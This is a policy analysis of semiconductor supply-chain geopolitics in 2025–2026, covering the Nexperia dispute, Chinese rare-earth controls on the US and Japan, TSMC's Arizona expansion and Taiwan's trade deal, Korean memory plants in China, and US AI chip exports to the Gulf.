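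Tom's Hardware infers from the timing that the American rule prompted the Dutch move, but court papers from October 2025 are better evidence of a link. They record that American officials told Dutch diplomats in June that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace its chief executive to win an exemption. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) confirms that it was trying to secure that exemption. But the directors had serious complaints of their own, and the judges provisionally found grounds for them. American pressure probably made the Dutch government act sooner, without being its only reason.

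### China's export halt and the American deal

On 4 October China's commerce ministry began requiring a licence for every delivery from Nexperia's Chinese sites to customers. Karremans told parliament that long waits and uncertainty over the licences caused shortages and stopped production at some companies, even though the Malaysian and Philippine plants kept working. Carmakers warned that their stocks would last only weeks, according to Automotive Logistics' *Semiconductor supply chain disruption*. AP's *Dutch government says it's relinquishing control of Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia* (2025) reports that Honda had to shut a factory in Mexico.

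Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October. On 1 November China announced that it would exempt some Nexperia chips, and the United States agreed to suspend the Affiliates Rule. The German broadcaster DW cites a Wall Street Journal report that the exemption came out of the Trump-Xi meeting. The Dutch government seems to have had little part in that agreement. Karremans described its terms to parliament from published reports, which Dutch officials were still checking.

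Karremans suspended the order on 19 November, calling this a response to Chinese goodwill. Nexperia must still tell the ministry if it moves equipment or knowledge between its sites. The court's measures stayed in place, so Wingtech did not regain control.

The dispute has since moved to Dutch and Chinese courts. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation into Nexperia and upheld Zhang's suspension (Reuters, *Dutch court orders investigation into Nexperia, upholds previous decisions*, 2026). The judges cited export-control risks and conflicts of interest (Preiss, *Nexperia management to be probed, Dutch court orders after chip supply crisis*, 2026). In May Wingtech filed a claim of about €1 billion in Guangdong (EconoTimes, *Nexperia Says It Seeks Damages From Wingtech, Founder in Dutch Court*, 2026). A Chinese court then froze up to 2.14 billion yuan (about $330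 million) of assets belonging to Nexperia and its equipment arm (AsiaOne, *Chinese court freezes $381m of Nexperia assets in Wingtech case*, 2026). In November Nexperia sued Wingtech, Zhang and its own Chinese branch for $2 billion (Evertiq, *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages*, 2026).

The court-appointed officials are now looking for investors to take a minority or majority stake in Nexperia. Wingtech alleges that the officials proposed separating the Chinese operations, but they deny planning to divide the company, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026) reports that Wingtech's shares lost more than 70% of their value in 2026. A majority sale would probably take Nexperia outside the Affiliates Rule permanently. Without one, the rule could apply to Nexperia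 again when the American suspension ends in January.

### How China controls rare earths

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals. China refines more than 90% of the world's supply, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Since April 2025, when China was retaliating against Trump's tariffs, Chinese exporters have needed licences for seven of the metals, including yttrium, dysprosium and terbium. The commerce ministry examines who will use the material and for what. Because officials decide case by case, they can cut off a buyer by leaving applications unanswered, without announcing a ban.

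A finished AI processor contains very little of these metals, but the equipment that makes it depends on them. Etching tools use plasma, a corrosive, electrically charged gas, and yttrium coatings keep it from eating away the inside of the tool. Yttrium has no easy substitute (Alper, 2026, *US, Japanese officials discussed China’s yttrium curbs ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*). Dysprosium and terbium help permanent magnets keep their strength when hot, and lithography machines use such magnets in the motors that position the wafer.

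China controls some other metals that chipmakers use. Tungsten forms the tiny contacts between transistors and their wiring. Gallium goes into chips for radar, power supplies and optical links.

In October 2025 China announced much broader controls. These added five more rare earths, processing equipment and some battery materials, and required licences for certain goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths. For many of those goods, the rule applied if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value, whereas the threshold under the American de minimis rule is usually 25%. Officials would also have reviewed case by case any exports of rare earths for making logic chips of 14 nanometres or finer.

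After the Busan meeting, China suspended the October measures for a year, and on 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The state-run Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that China also extended, to 27 January, its suspension of a 2024 ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but that sales to the American military remain banned. The April 2025 licensing system has remained in force throughout.

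### China's restrictions on Japan

In November 2025 the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could trigger a Japanese military response. On 6 January 2026 China banned exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military applications, to Japanese military users and for any purpose that could strengthen Japan's military. China did not specify which goods the ban covered, according to *Japan decries Chinese export restrictions that could cripple defenses* (Chavez, 2026).

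*China Defends Japan Export Curbs Amid Yttrium Shortage Warning* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that on 24 February China banned all dual-use exports to 20 Japanese organisations and put another 20 on a watch list. In June it added 20 more organisations to each group. *China tightens dual-use export controls on Japanese entities* (China Daily, 2026) names the National Institute for Defense Studies and several Mitsubishi defence contractors among those banned in June. The June ban also forbids people outside China from passing Chinese dual-use goods to the banned organisations. To supply a company on the watch list, an exporter must submit a risk assessment and promise in writing that the goods will not help Japan's military. The government has no deadline for deciding on these applications.

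China sent Japan no dysprosium, terbium or unalloyed yttrium from January to at least May, according to Chinese trade data reported in Japan Today's *China has stalled Japan-bound exports of various critical minerals*. Its exports of rare-earth magnets to Japan fell by 35% in May. It also stopped sending molybdenum powder, some tungsten products and, until April, some gallium products. Exports of germanium and graphite barely changed, so the restrictions were not a general embargo on minerals.

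The controls also affected civilian industry. Alper reports that Japanese companies mentioned rare earths in nearly 200 stock-exchange filings in May and June. In more than two-thirds of these, they said that export controls were hurting business or could do so. The filings do not measure lost output, and many describe only a risk. Naumova (2026) in *Kommersant*, citing a Financial Times report, writes that by October Japan had only enough yttrium in stock to last a few months. Yttrium cost $9 a kilogram in China and at least $1,150 outside it, roughly 130 times as much.

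### Beijing's account of its measures

The Chinese government presents its measures as lawful responses to others' actions. It blamed the chip shortage on the Dutch government's "improper intervention in the internal affairs of enterprises", and accused the United States of meddling in the Dutch proceedings to remove Zhang, according to The Jakarta Post's *China to exempt some Nexperia chips from export ban* (2025). On this view, Wingtech bought Nexperia legally, and six years later a Dutch minister and a Dutch court took away its control of the company.

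Chinese officials describe rare-earth licensing as legal and in line with international practice. They can point to American law, which has long used lists of forbidden buyers, checks on end users and jurisdiction over goods made abroad. The commerce ministry calls its measures against Japan "completely justified, reasonable and lawful". The foreign ministry says they are meant to prevent Japan's "remilitarization" and attempts to acquire nuclear weapons, according to *Export controls on Japan aim to prevent 'remilitarization,' nuclear ambitions* (Global Times, 2026).

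This argument is strongest for China's restrictions on Japan's defence institutes. The United States denies advanced chips to China partly to hold back its military, so it could hardly object in principle when China refuses materials to the military of a country that might fight China over Taiwan. The argument is weaker for Nexperia's chips, which mostly go into cars and consumer electronics. Karremans argued that export controls exist to stop the spread of weapons and should rest on clear security grounds, and China gave none for these chips.

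China has also used its controls as bargaining chips. It justified them on national security grounds, but a researcher at a Chinese government institute told Global Times that the latest suspension showed "goodwill and flexibility", which suggests that the controls were negotiable. The United States gave up the Affiliates Rule in the same deal, so the criticism applies to both governments.

### Who pays for the retaliation

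The case that partners pay for American policy starts from how differently China now treats the United States and Japan.

| Chinese measure | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Seven rare earths under licence since April 2025 | Licences still required; no yttrium arrived in January, May or June 2026 | Licences still required; no dysprosium, terbium or unalloyed yttrium from January to at least May 2026 |
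| Five rare earths added in October 2025 | Suspended to 10 January 2027 | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
| Gallium | Ban suspended to 27 January 2027 | No exports of some products from January to April 2026 |
| Listed organisations | Controls on 16 suspended to January 2027 | 40 banned from receiving dual-use goods, others on a watch list |
| Military users | Banned | Banned |

The 16 American organisations can receive dual-use goods again if the exporter gets a licence, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Washington can also intervene for individual companies. Alper describes a large American firm that was losing hundreds of millions of dollars a month until the White House persuaded Beijing to approve its supplies. Japan has had to ask the US government and American companies to lobby Beijing for it. Japan and the United States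 are funding new mines and refineries, but these will take years to replace Chinese supplies.

Even so, China has retaliated against the United States too. The United States was the main target of the April 2025 controls, and the yttrium shortage stopped work in several American industries. *US, Japan race to secure chip-grade minerals as China curbs exports* (Pao, 2026) reports that American and British chipmakers can still get enough critical minerals, but with more paperwork and at higher prices. America's partners have also gained from its truce with China. The truce kept the October 2025 controls from applying to them and restarted Nexperia's exports, for which the Netherlands had no comparable concession to offer.

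China acted against the Netherlands over a Chinese-owned company, in a dispute that American pressure only partly caused, and against Japan over Takaichi's remarks on Taiwan. It did not impose either set of measures simply because a partner enforced American export controls. Both countries had controlled exports of chipmaking tools since 2023 without facing country-specific Chinese measures on this scale. China did restrict gallium and germanium exports days after the Dutch government published its tool controls, but it required licences for exports to every country.

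A partner in a dispute with China has less to bargain with than the United States does, and an American truce with China covers the partner's dispute only if Washington chooses to include it. The 2025 truce included Nexperia's exports, but in 2026 Beijing extended its concessions to the United States while keeping its restrictions on Japan. If the MATCH Act passes and the Dutch and Japanese governments tighten their export controls to meet its deadline, China could retaliate against them alone.

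## Taiwan and South Korea: advanced factories and memory

ASML and Tokyo Electron sell many of their most advanced machines to TSMC in Taiwan and to Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. TSMC makes nearly all leading AI processors, and the two Korean companies make most of the memory that sits beside them. The Trump administration has used tariffs to press all three to build in the United States. It has also put their factories in China on one-year licences.

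### Why AI processors depend on TSMC

Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design competing AI processors but nearly always hire TSMC to make them. Taiwan still makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026). Samsung and Intel also run advanced factories, but AI processors are unusually large, and large chips are hard to make without faults.

Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. In the simplest model it depends on how common defects are and how big the chip is:

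yield = e^(−defects per cm² × chip area in cm²)

Suppose one factory has 0.1 defects per square centimetre and its competitor has 0.2 (invented figures). The yields would be 90% and 82% for a phone processor of 1 square centimetre, but 45% and 20% for an AI die of 8 square centimetres. Designers reduce these losses by adding spare circuits and switching off faulty ones, but the factory with fewer defects keeps a large advantage. Changing factories is also slow, because engineers fit a design to one company's process and would have to redo much of the layout and testing for another.

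Customers also depend on TSMC for packaging. A lithography machine cannot expose much more than 8 square centimetres at once, so Nvidia's recent processors join two large dies, with memory placed around them. TSMC connects these pieces using a method called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), which mounts them on a base with much finer wiring than a circuit board. A mistake at this stage can ruin working processors and memory. In 2023 and 2024, a shortage of CoWoS capacity limited Nvidia's processor sales more than a shortage of wafers did.

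Wafers have since become scarce too. In April, TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said the company would expand 3-nanometre production because of AI demand, although it does not normally expand a process once it has reached its planned size (TrendForce, 2026). TSMC uses its 3-nanometre process to make some of the base dies that control stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so Korean memory partly depends on Taiwan as well.

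### The US-Taiwan agreement of 2026

The United States does not formally recognise Taiwan, so the two sides' unofficial embassies signed the agreement. It has two parts, the first of which is a memorandum of 15 January. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Fact Sheet* on the memorandum lists at least $250 billion of direct investment by Taiwanese companies in American chip, energy and AI production, plus at least $250 billion of government credit guarantees to help more companies invest. In return, the general US tariff on Taiwanese goods fell from 20% to 15%.

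A trade agreement followed in February. According to USTR's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, Taiwan will remove or reduce 99% of its tariff barriers. It also plans to buy $84.8 billion of American energy, aircraft and power equipment between 2025 and 2029. Taiwan's legislature had to review the agreement before it could take effect.

The most important terms for the chip industry concern a tariff that the United States has mostly not imposed yet. Section 232 of the US Trade Expansion Act allows tariffs on national security grounds. The United States promised that if it imposed such a tariff on chips, a Taiwanese company building a US factory could import chips duty-free during construction, up to 2.5 times the factory's planned capacity. Once the factory was finished, the limit would fall to 1.5 times its capacity.

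For example, a company building a plant for 20,000 wafers a month (an invented figure) could import the equivalent of 50,000 wafers a month duty-free during construction. After completion, it could import 30,000 duty-free and make 20,000 locally, for the same total of 50,000. If it used its whole allowance, it would then make 40% of its American supply in the United States.

The Trump administration has also used 40% as its political target, though officials and analysts define it differently. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick says the deal called for Taiwan to move 40% of its chip production to the United States, according to Taipei Times' *Taiwan to announce at least US$20bn in US chip investments* (2026). The Stimson Center describes the goal as meeting 40% of American demand for advanced chips from domestic factories, a much smaller amount. Taiwanese Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun called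 Lutnick's version "impossible" in February and said she had told the Americans so.

January's 25% tariff on advanced processors exempts those for American data centres. According to *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026), importers paid almost no tariff on servers worth $143.2 billion in the first half of 2026. In September Lutnick said of plans for a broader tariff, "If you build here, you don't pay". Taiwan's Central News Agency (2026) reported that Cheng had already asked Washington to settle Taiwan's quotas before imposing the broader tariff, and hoped it would come as late as possible.

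### Progress in Arizona

TSMC's planned spending in the United States has grown more than sixfold since 2022. In December 2022, TSMC (2022) expected to spend $40 billion on two Arizona factories and start 3-nanometre production in 2026. In July 2026 it raised the total to $265 billion for 12 factories and packaging plants, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026).

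| Arizona factory | Process | Status |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4 nm | Volume production since late 2024 |
| Second | 3 nm | Tools due from late 2026; volume production planned for the second half of 2027 |
| Third | 2 nm and a refinement called A16 | Tools due from September 2027 |
| Fourth | 2 nm or newer | Site preparation under way by July 2026 |
| Fifth | Not specified | Construction began on 4 December 2026; no public production date |

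The first factory's yields are comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona*. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the factory now contributes to TSMC's profits. These results answer the early doubt that American workers and costs would make the project unworkable. The second factory is a year behind the 2022 plan. TSMC had delayed it to 2028, then brought it forward because American customers wanted chips sooner, according to Wei in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). Most recently, TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona factory, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

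Packaging has lagged behind chipmaking in Arizona. Nvidia showed its first Arizona-made wafer for its Blackwell processors in October 2025, but the chips still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. TSMC plans to build advanced packaging plants at its Arizona site. Until they open, AI processors made there must be packaged in Taiwan or by another company.

US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick says the US share of world chip production was below 2% when Trump took office and is heading towards 40%. His department's fact sheet gives a share of just under 10% in 2024, so the lower figure may count only advanced chips. The 40% figure refers to planned production. TSMC expects about 30% of its capacity for 2-nanometre and newer chips to be in Arizona once it has built all the factories it has announced, several of which have no completion date.

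Taiwan's government also limits how advanced the American plants can be. Under a policy officials call "N-2", the processes chipmakers use abroad must be at least two generations older than their newest at home. A 2025 amendment to the Industrial Innovation Act strengthened the government's power to reject overseas investments or attach conditions to them.

How tightly the policy restricts TSMC depends on what officials count as a generation. TSMC has made 2-nanometre chips in Taiwan since late 2025. When its Arizona site starts making 3-nanometre chips in 2027, it will be one generation behind, or two if Taiwan is already producing A16 and officials count A16 as a separate generation. The gap is easier to measure in years. Taiwan began making 3-nanometre chips at the end of 2022, nearly five years before Arizona is due to. If the third Arizona factory starts production a year after receiving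 its tools, it will begin making 2-nanometre chips about three years after Taiwan did.

The gap is therefore shrinking, but TSMC still introduces each process in Taiwan. TweakTown's *TSMC begins work on 'world's most advanced' chip fab* reports that TSMC's 1.4-nanometre process, A14, should enter mass production in Taichung in the second half of 2028. Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (2026) confirms that A14 will also come to Arizona but gives no date.

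### Does the "silicon shield" protect Taiwan?

The journalist Craig Addison popularised the phrase "silicon shield" in the early 2000s. It refers to the claims that China will not attack Taiwan because a war would destroy factories its own economy needs, and that the United States will help defend Taiwan because the American economy needs those factories too.

The argument that China's need for Taiwanese chips deters it from attacking has become weaker. American rules now stop TSMC from making advanced AI processors for Chinese customers, so China has less to lose than it did before 2022. It still buys large quantities of ordinary Taiwanese chips for the electronics its factories assemble, and losing them would be costly. But Chinese leaders treat unification as a matter of sovereignty, and nobody outside Beijing knows how much weight they would give a chip shortage. Since the United States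 relies on TSMC's most advanced processes more than China does, Beijing might even see their loss as a relative gain.

Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invader could not run the company's factories, because they need constant contact with suppliers abroad. "Broken Nest", a 2021 article by Jared McKinney and Peter Harris in the US Army War College's journal, proposed that Taiwan credibly threaten to destroy its own factories if China invaded. The proposal assumes that the factories' existence alone is not enough to deter China.

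The Arizona factories bear more directly on the claim about the United States. Washington has no treaty obligation to defend Taiwan and deliberately does not say whether it would. Many Taiwanese fear that a US president with enough chips made at home would find it easier to stay out of a war. The Stimson Center reports that the Trump administration's forceful approach has reduced Taiwanese trust in the United States. It still expects closer cooperation to strengthen the shield, since most of America's supply will keep coming from Taiwan for years. Taiwan also takes part in Pax Silica, a US-led supply-chain coalition, but has not signed its declaration (Focus Taiwan, *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit*, 2026).

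Lutnick argued the opposite in 2025, saying that if almost all advanced chips come from Taiwan, the United States could not get the chips it would need to defend the island. A Chinese blockade would cut off American weapons makers and data centres from Taiwanese chips at the start of a conflict, and a president who expected that might hesitate to enter it. Factories in Arizona would make a long war easier to sustain.

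Both sides can be right, because the American armed forces and their suppliers use only a small part of TSMC's output. TSMC's Arizona factories could probably meet that demand long before they could make enough chips for Nvidia's and Apple's ordinary customers. American defence may therefore depend less on Taiwan within a few years, but losing Taiwan would remain an economic disaster well into the 2030s. The factories seem unlikely to end America's interest in Taiwan this decade. But Taiwan is giving up some of the protection it gets from that interest without a security guarantee in return, since neither American fact sheet on the 2026 agreement mentions one.

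### High-bandwidth memory and its Korean suppliers

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) uses the same kind of memory cells as an ordinary computer, but the manufacturer thins a dozen or so memory dies, stacks them and connects them through thousands of tiny vertical holes filled with metal. A stack in Nvidia's H200 can exchange data over 1,024 connections at once, compared with 64 for a typical memory module.

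bandwidth = number of connections × bits per second on each ÷ 8

Each connection in a memory stack carries 6.25 billion bits per second, which lets one stack move 800 gigabytes per second. The H200's six stacks together move 4,800 gigabytes per second, so the chip falls under the limit of 6,500 gigabytes per second in the American rule on chip sales to China.

Memory speed matters because a language model must read its parameters each time it produces a word or part of one. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes. A single H200 could read all of it at most 69 times a second, which limits it to 69 words or parts of words a second for one user, however fast it does the arithmetic. Data centres serve many users with each read, but they also need fast memory to keep expensive processors busy.

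SK Hynix has led the market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) because it became Nvidia's main supplier early. Samsung, the larger memory company overall, spent much of 2024 and 2025 trying to get its HBM through Nvidia's tests. Counterpoint Research estimated that SK Hynix had 62% of the market in the second quarter of 2025 and Samsung 17%. Samsung has since recovered with the next generation, HBM4, which it began shipping in February 2026. Their competition helps Nvidia but not China, which cannot legally buy HBM from either company.

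### From open-ended waivers to yearly licences

Samsung and SK Hynix make their HBM in South Korea, but much of their ordinary memory in China. Samsung produces flash memory, which stores data when the power is off, in Xi'an. SK Hynix makes working memory (DRAM) in Wuxi and flash in Dalian, at a plant it bought from Intel in a $9 billion deal. Estimates from around 2025 suggest that Xi'an makes roughly 40% of Samsung's flash and Wuxi a similar share of SK Hynix's DRAM.

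The American controls of October 2022 restricted equipment for advanced memory factories in China, regardless of who owned them. The US government gave the Korean companies a one-year exemption. In October 2023 it replaced the exemption with "validated end-user" status, which let the named factories receive approved American equipment indefinitely without separate licences.

On 29 August 2025 BIS announced that it would withdraw the status at the end of the year. It said it would grant licences for the factories to keep operating, but not to expand capacity or upgrade their technology. TSMC lost the same status for its older plant in Nanjing. Just before the deadline, Washington approved yearly licences for 2026.

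BIS had a reasonable argument. American-owned chipmakers did not have this privilege, and an open-ended permission let foreign companies keep adding American tools to factories that a hostile government could seize. A yearly licence also lets officials see what the factories plan to install. The Korean companies can reply that they built or bought the plants legally, often before the controls existed, and that losing them would send customers to Chinese memory makers such as YMTC and CXMT.

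Samsung and SK Hynix had not received their yearly licences for 2027 by 9 December 2026, according to Kwon (2026) in *iNews24*. The MATCH Act's exemption for foreign-owned factories in China covers only the act's own restrictions, so both companies would still need the licences.

### Planning a factory one year at a time

Suppose SK Hynix orders an etching tool for Dalian in June 2026, and the supplier needs a year to build it and another six months to install and test it (both times are invented but realistic). SK Hynix would order the tool under its 2026 licence and receive it under a 2027 licence, if one is granted. The tool would start earning money in 2028 and need spare parts for years after that. Even if the company put the chance of each renewal at 90%, the chance of five renewals in a row would be only 59%.

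A licence that lets a factory operate but not upgrade also makes it less competitive over time. Memory makers compete mainly on cost per bit, which they lower by shrinking cells or stacking more layers. A Korean chip expert told Kwon that the plants in China do not make the newest products but produce in large volumes, and need regular upgrades to bring down their costs. High memory prices hide the problem for now, but when prices fall, factories with old equipment will be the first to lose money.

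American limits on chipmaking equipment in China can make it harder to fund factories in the United States, as with SK Hynix's operations in Dalian. Solidigm, SK Hynix's American flash-memory business, planned two factories in Marcy, New York, for about $45 billion, according to TechSpot's *US export restrictions on China threaten SK Hynix's plans* (2026). SK Hynix wanted to help pay for them by producing more in Dalian with American equipment. The Commerce Department was reluctant to approve the equipment because it could expand or upgrade a Chinese site, according to Lee's *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* (2026).

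The delay mattered because a federal tax credit for new American factories was due to close at the end of the year, according to Wang (2026) in *US chip curbs on China complicate SK Hynix's US$45 billion NAND plan*. The credit covers 35% of qualifying investment, so it would have been worth $15.75 billion if the whole project had qualified. On 4 December Reuters reported that Solidigm had dropped the plan, though the company says only that it is reviewing its options and has not made a decision. The licence was probably not the only reason, since Kwon also mentions high American production costs, unreliable access to power and doubts about subsidies.

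China's state-run Global Times urged Korean chipmakers to resist, arguing that Washington was making them bear the burden of American strategy. Yet a draft Chinese rule would require a licence to export the technology for bonding memory wafers together, which could threaten Samsung's and SK Hynix's reported patent deals with YMTC (Downing, 2026, *China's draft export rule threatens Samsung and SK hynix's reported patent licensing*). Korean flash makers may therefore need permission from Washington for their tools and from Beijing for some of their technology.

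### What each government conceded and obtained

South Korea reached its own tariff deal first, in July 2025, and settled the details that autumn.

| | Taiwan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| General US tariff under the deal | From 20% to 15% | From 25% to 15% |
| Investment promised | At least $250 billion by companies, plus $250 billion of credit guarantees | $350 billion: $200 billion in cash and $150 billion for shipbuilding |
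| Future chip tariffs | Duty-free quotas tied to new American factories | Terms no worse than those of a country with at least as much chip trade |
| Forced-labour tariff, July 2026 | 10% | 12.5% |
| Tariff proposed in November 2026 | 15%, or 25% if consultations fail | 15%, or 25% if consultations fail |

The two investment commitments are similar in size but impose different burdens. Most of Taiwan's $250 billion is private money that companies will spend on factories they own, and TSMC had announced much of it before the deal. South Korea's $200 billion is public money, which South Korea will pay at up to $20 billion a year into projects that the US president selects. South Korea and the United States will share the returns equally until South Korea has recovered its money, after which the United States will take 90%. But Seoul limited the yearly payments to protect its currency, and it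 gained American support for building nuclear-powered submarines.

Neither deal gave lasting certainty on tariffs. In January 2026, Trump threatened to restore the 25% rate because South Korea's parliament had not yet passed the investment law. In February, the US Supreme Court struck down the legal basis for the general tariffs on both countries. Washington replaced them with tariffs under Section 301 of the Trade Act, which targets unfair trade practices. It imposed the first of these in July on 60 economies for not doing enough to keep out goods made with forced labour, according to Hsiao (2026) in *Japan, Korea, and Taiwan face fresh 10-12.5% US tariffs*. The economist Tsai Ming-fang (2026) points out in *Newtalk* that Taiwan and the EU received the lowest rate.

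In November USTR (2026) ruled that 14 economies had unfair excess manufacturing capacity. The 15% tariff it proposed for Taiwan and South Korea would include the forced-labour tariff and ordinary duties, according to a Taiwanese government statement in *TaiwanHot* (2026). Hearings begin on 25 January 2027. The proposal leaves out chips, which Washington is handling under Section 232.

TSMC's near-monopoly has won Taiwan only slightly better tariff terms than South Korea's. One reason is that neither government can easily threaten to stop selling chips. TSMC earns about three-quarters of its revenue from North American customers, and Taiwan relies on American weapons. South Korea has a defence treaty with the United States and hosts American troops, but the United States has its own memory maker, Micron, and Samsung and SK Hynix need American permission to equip their plants in China. Taiwan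 has much less production at risk there.

Taiwan's advantage is clearer on future chip tariffs, where it has written quotas and South Korea has a promise of equal treatment. That promise is hard to apply because the quotas depend on how much a company builds in the United States. After Lutnick's remarks in September, the presidential office in Seoul said the details had not been settled, according to The Korea Times' *Cheong Wa Dae says no details finalized after Lutnick's remarks* (2026). Samsung is building a chip factory in Taylor, Texas, which should count towards a quota. SK Hynix is building only a packaging plant, in Indiana, for more than $4 billion, and it is unclear whether packaging would count. Without the New York factories, SK Hynix could have the weakest claim to duty-free access, although it leads the HBM market.

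## The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia: hosting American chips

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia can provide the buildings, electricity and money that AI processors require. Since May 2025 the Trump administration has agreed to let them have far more American chips than the Biden administration allowed. Most of the data centres they have announced do not exist yet. In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged three Amazon data centres in the Gulf, and the UAE has since begun to redesign its largest project.

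### What the Gulf states offer and want

The industry measures data centres by the electricity they can draw. A gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, would run roughly 500,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026). American developers often wait years for a grid connection of that size. The Gulf states can build quickly because they have cheap gas and strong sunlight, as well as a nuclear plant in the UAE, and because state-owned companies control much of the land, power and capital a project needs. Seven months after the UAE announced its main AI campus, more than 5,000 people were working on the site, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025).

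The UAE's location also helps. Nearly half of the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometres of the country, close enough for AI services to respond without much delay, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). But the UAE's power supply is limited. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, reports that the finished campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the country's current demand.

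Both governments want industries that will outlast oil. Peng Xiao, who runs the Emirati AI company G42, presents AI services as a possible export for the UAE, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). There is also demand within the country, where Microsoft estimated in 2025 that 59.4% of people used generative AI, the highest share of any country. Neither state can make the chips that AI services require, and for two years Washington was reluctant to supply them.

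### G42's break with Huawei

Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. The company used Huawei equipment and had invested in Chinese technology firms, so American officials feared it would pass chips or knowledge to China. The United States began restricting sales of advanced chips to the Gulf in 2023. In January 2024 the chairman of the House committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider putting G42 on the Entity List.

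G42 responded by siding with the United States, saying it would remove Chinese hardware and had sold its Chinese investments. In April 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy a $1.5 billion stake in G42, largely because G42 promised to unwind its ties with Huawei, according to NDTV's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE* (2025).

The two companies also signed a binding agreement on cybersecurity, physical security, export controls, data protection and customer checks, which they wrote in consultation with both governments. It was a contract between companies rather than a treaty, but Microsoft had a strong reason to enforce it because it needed American licences for its own data centres in the UAE.

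Those licences came slowly. Under Biden, Microsoft brought in chips with the combined computing power of 21,500 Nvidia A100s, a processor from 2020. In September 2025 the Trump administration let it ship the equivalent of 60,400 more A100s. The new chips were to be GB300s, each many times as powerful as an A100, so there were probably fewer than 10,000 of them.

### The campus agreement of May 2025

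The Trump administration dropped Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped chip sales to the UAE, and negotiated with Gulf governments one at a time. During Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the US and the UAE announced a 5-gigawatt data center campus that G42 would build and operate with American companies.

The first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion cluster for OpenAI. Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and Japan's SoftBank are the other partners. G42 was still discussing the remaining four gigawatts with large American cloud companies in October 2025, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI*.

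The United States planned to approve up to 500,000 advanced chips a year for the UAE, a fifth of them for G42. Using the Middle East Institute's ratio of chips to data center capacity, that many chips would fill about one gigawatt a year. NDTV reports that American officials had earlier considered a limit of about 100,000, and that some thought Washington got too little in return for the increase, particularly on China.

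In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The UAE had also promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, but has not broken that sum down by project.

### Conditions on the chips

American officials have described the ownership rules differently. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said American cloud companies would own and operate the "vast majority" of the chips in the UAE. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Congress that allies could buy chips if approved American companies ran both the data centre and the cloud service. G42 could run its fifth of the chips itself under Sacks's description, but Lutnick's seems to rule that out.

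The rules on renting are clearer. The May 2025 announcement reserved the campus's computing for large American cloud companies and other approved providers, which must check who their customers are. The November 2026 rule on remote access also covers large rentals to Chinese companies in the Gulf.

The Commerce Department attached "rigorous security and reporting requirements" when it authorised chip sales to G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain in November 2025, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. The Middle East Institute, which supports the sales, urged the department to publish the requirements so that companies could build to meet them. G42 (2025) says that it will govern the chips through its Regulated Technology Environment, a compliance system that it designed and that it says has American approval. Outsiders cannot easily check that assurance without seeing the requirements.

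The UAE must also invest one dollar in the United States for every dollar of chips it receives. Washington could hold the Emiratis to this promise by delaying licences, and it granted the first ones only after the UAE had made concrete investment plans.

### From licences to an exemption

In October 2025 the Commerce Department licensed several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for Oracle and other US firms operating in the UAE, but none for G42. A month later it authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. At the Middle East Institute's ratio of chips to power, 35,000 chips would use about 70 megawatts, just over a third of what Stargate UAE's first stage can supply.

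In July 2026 the administration went much further, exempting the UAE government and approved companies, including G42 and its cloud business Core42, from licence requirements for advanced AI chips, according to Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*. The exemption also covers American companies in the country, including Amazon and xAI. Ata (2026), in *Major US boost for UAE*, writes that the UAE became the first Arab state in group A:5, a category of favoured export destinations that includes Japan, South Korea and most NATO members.

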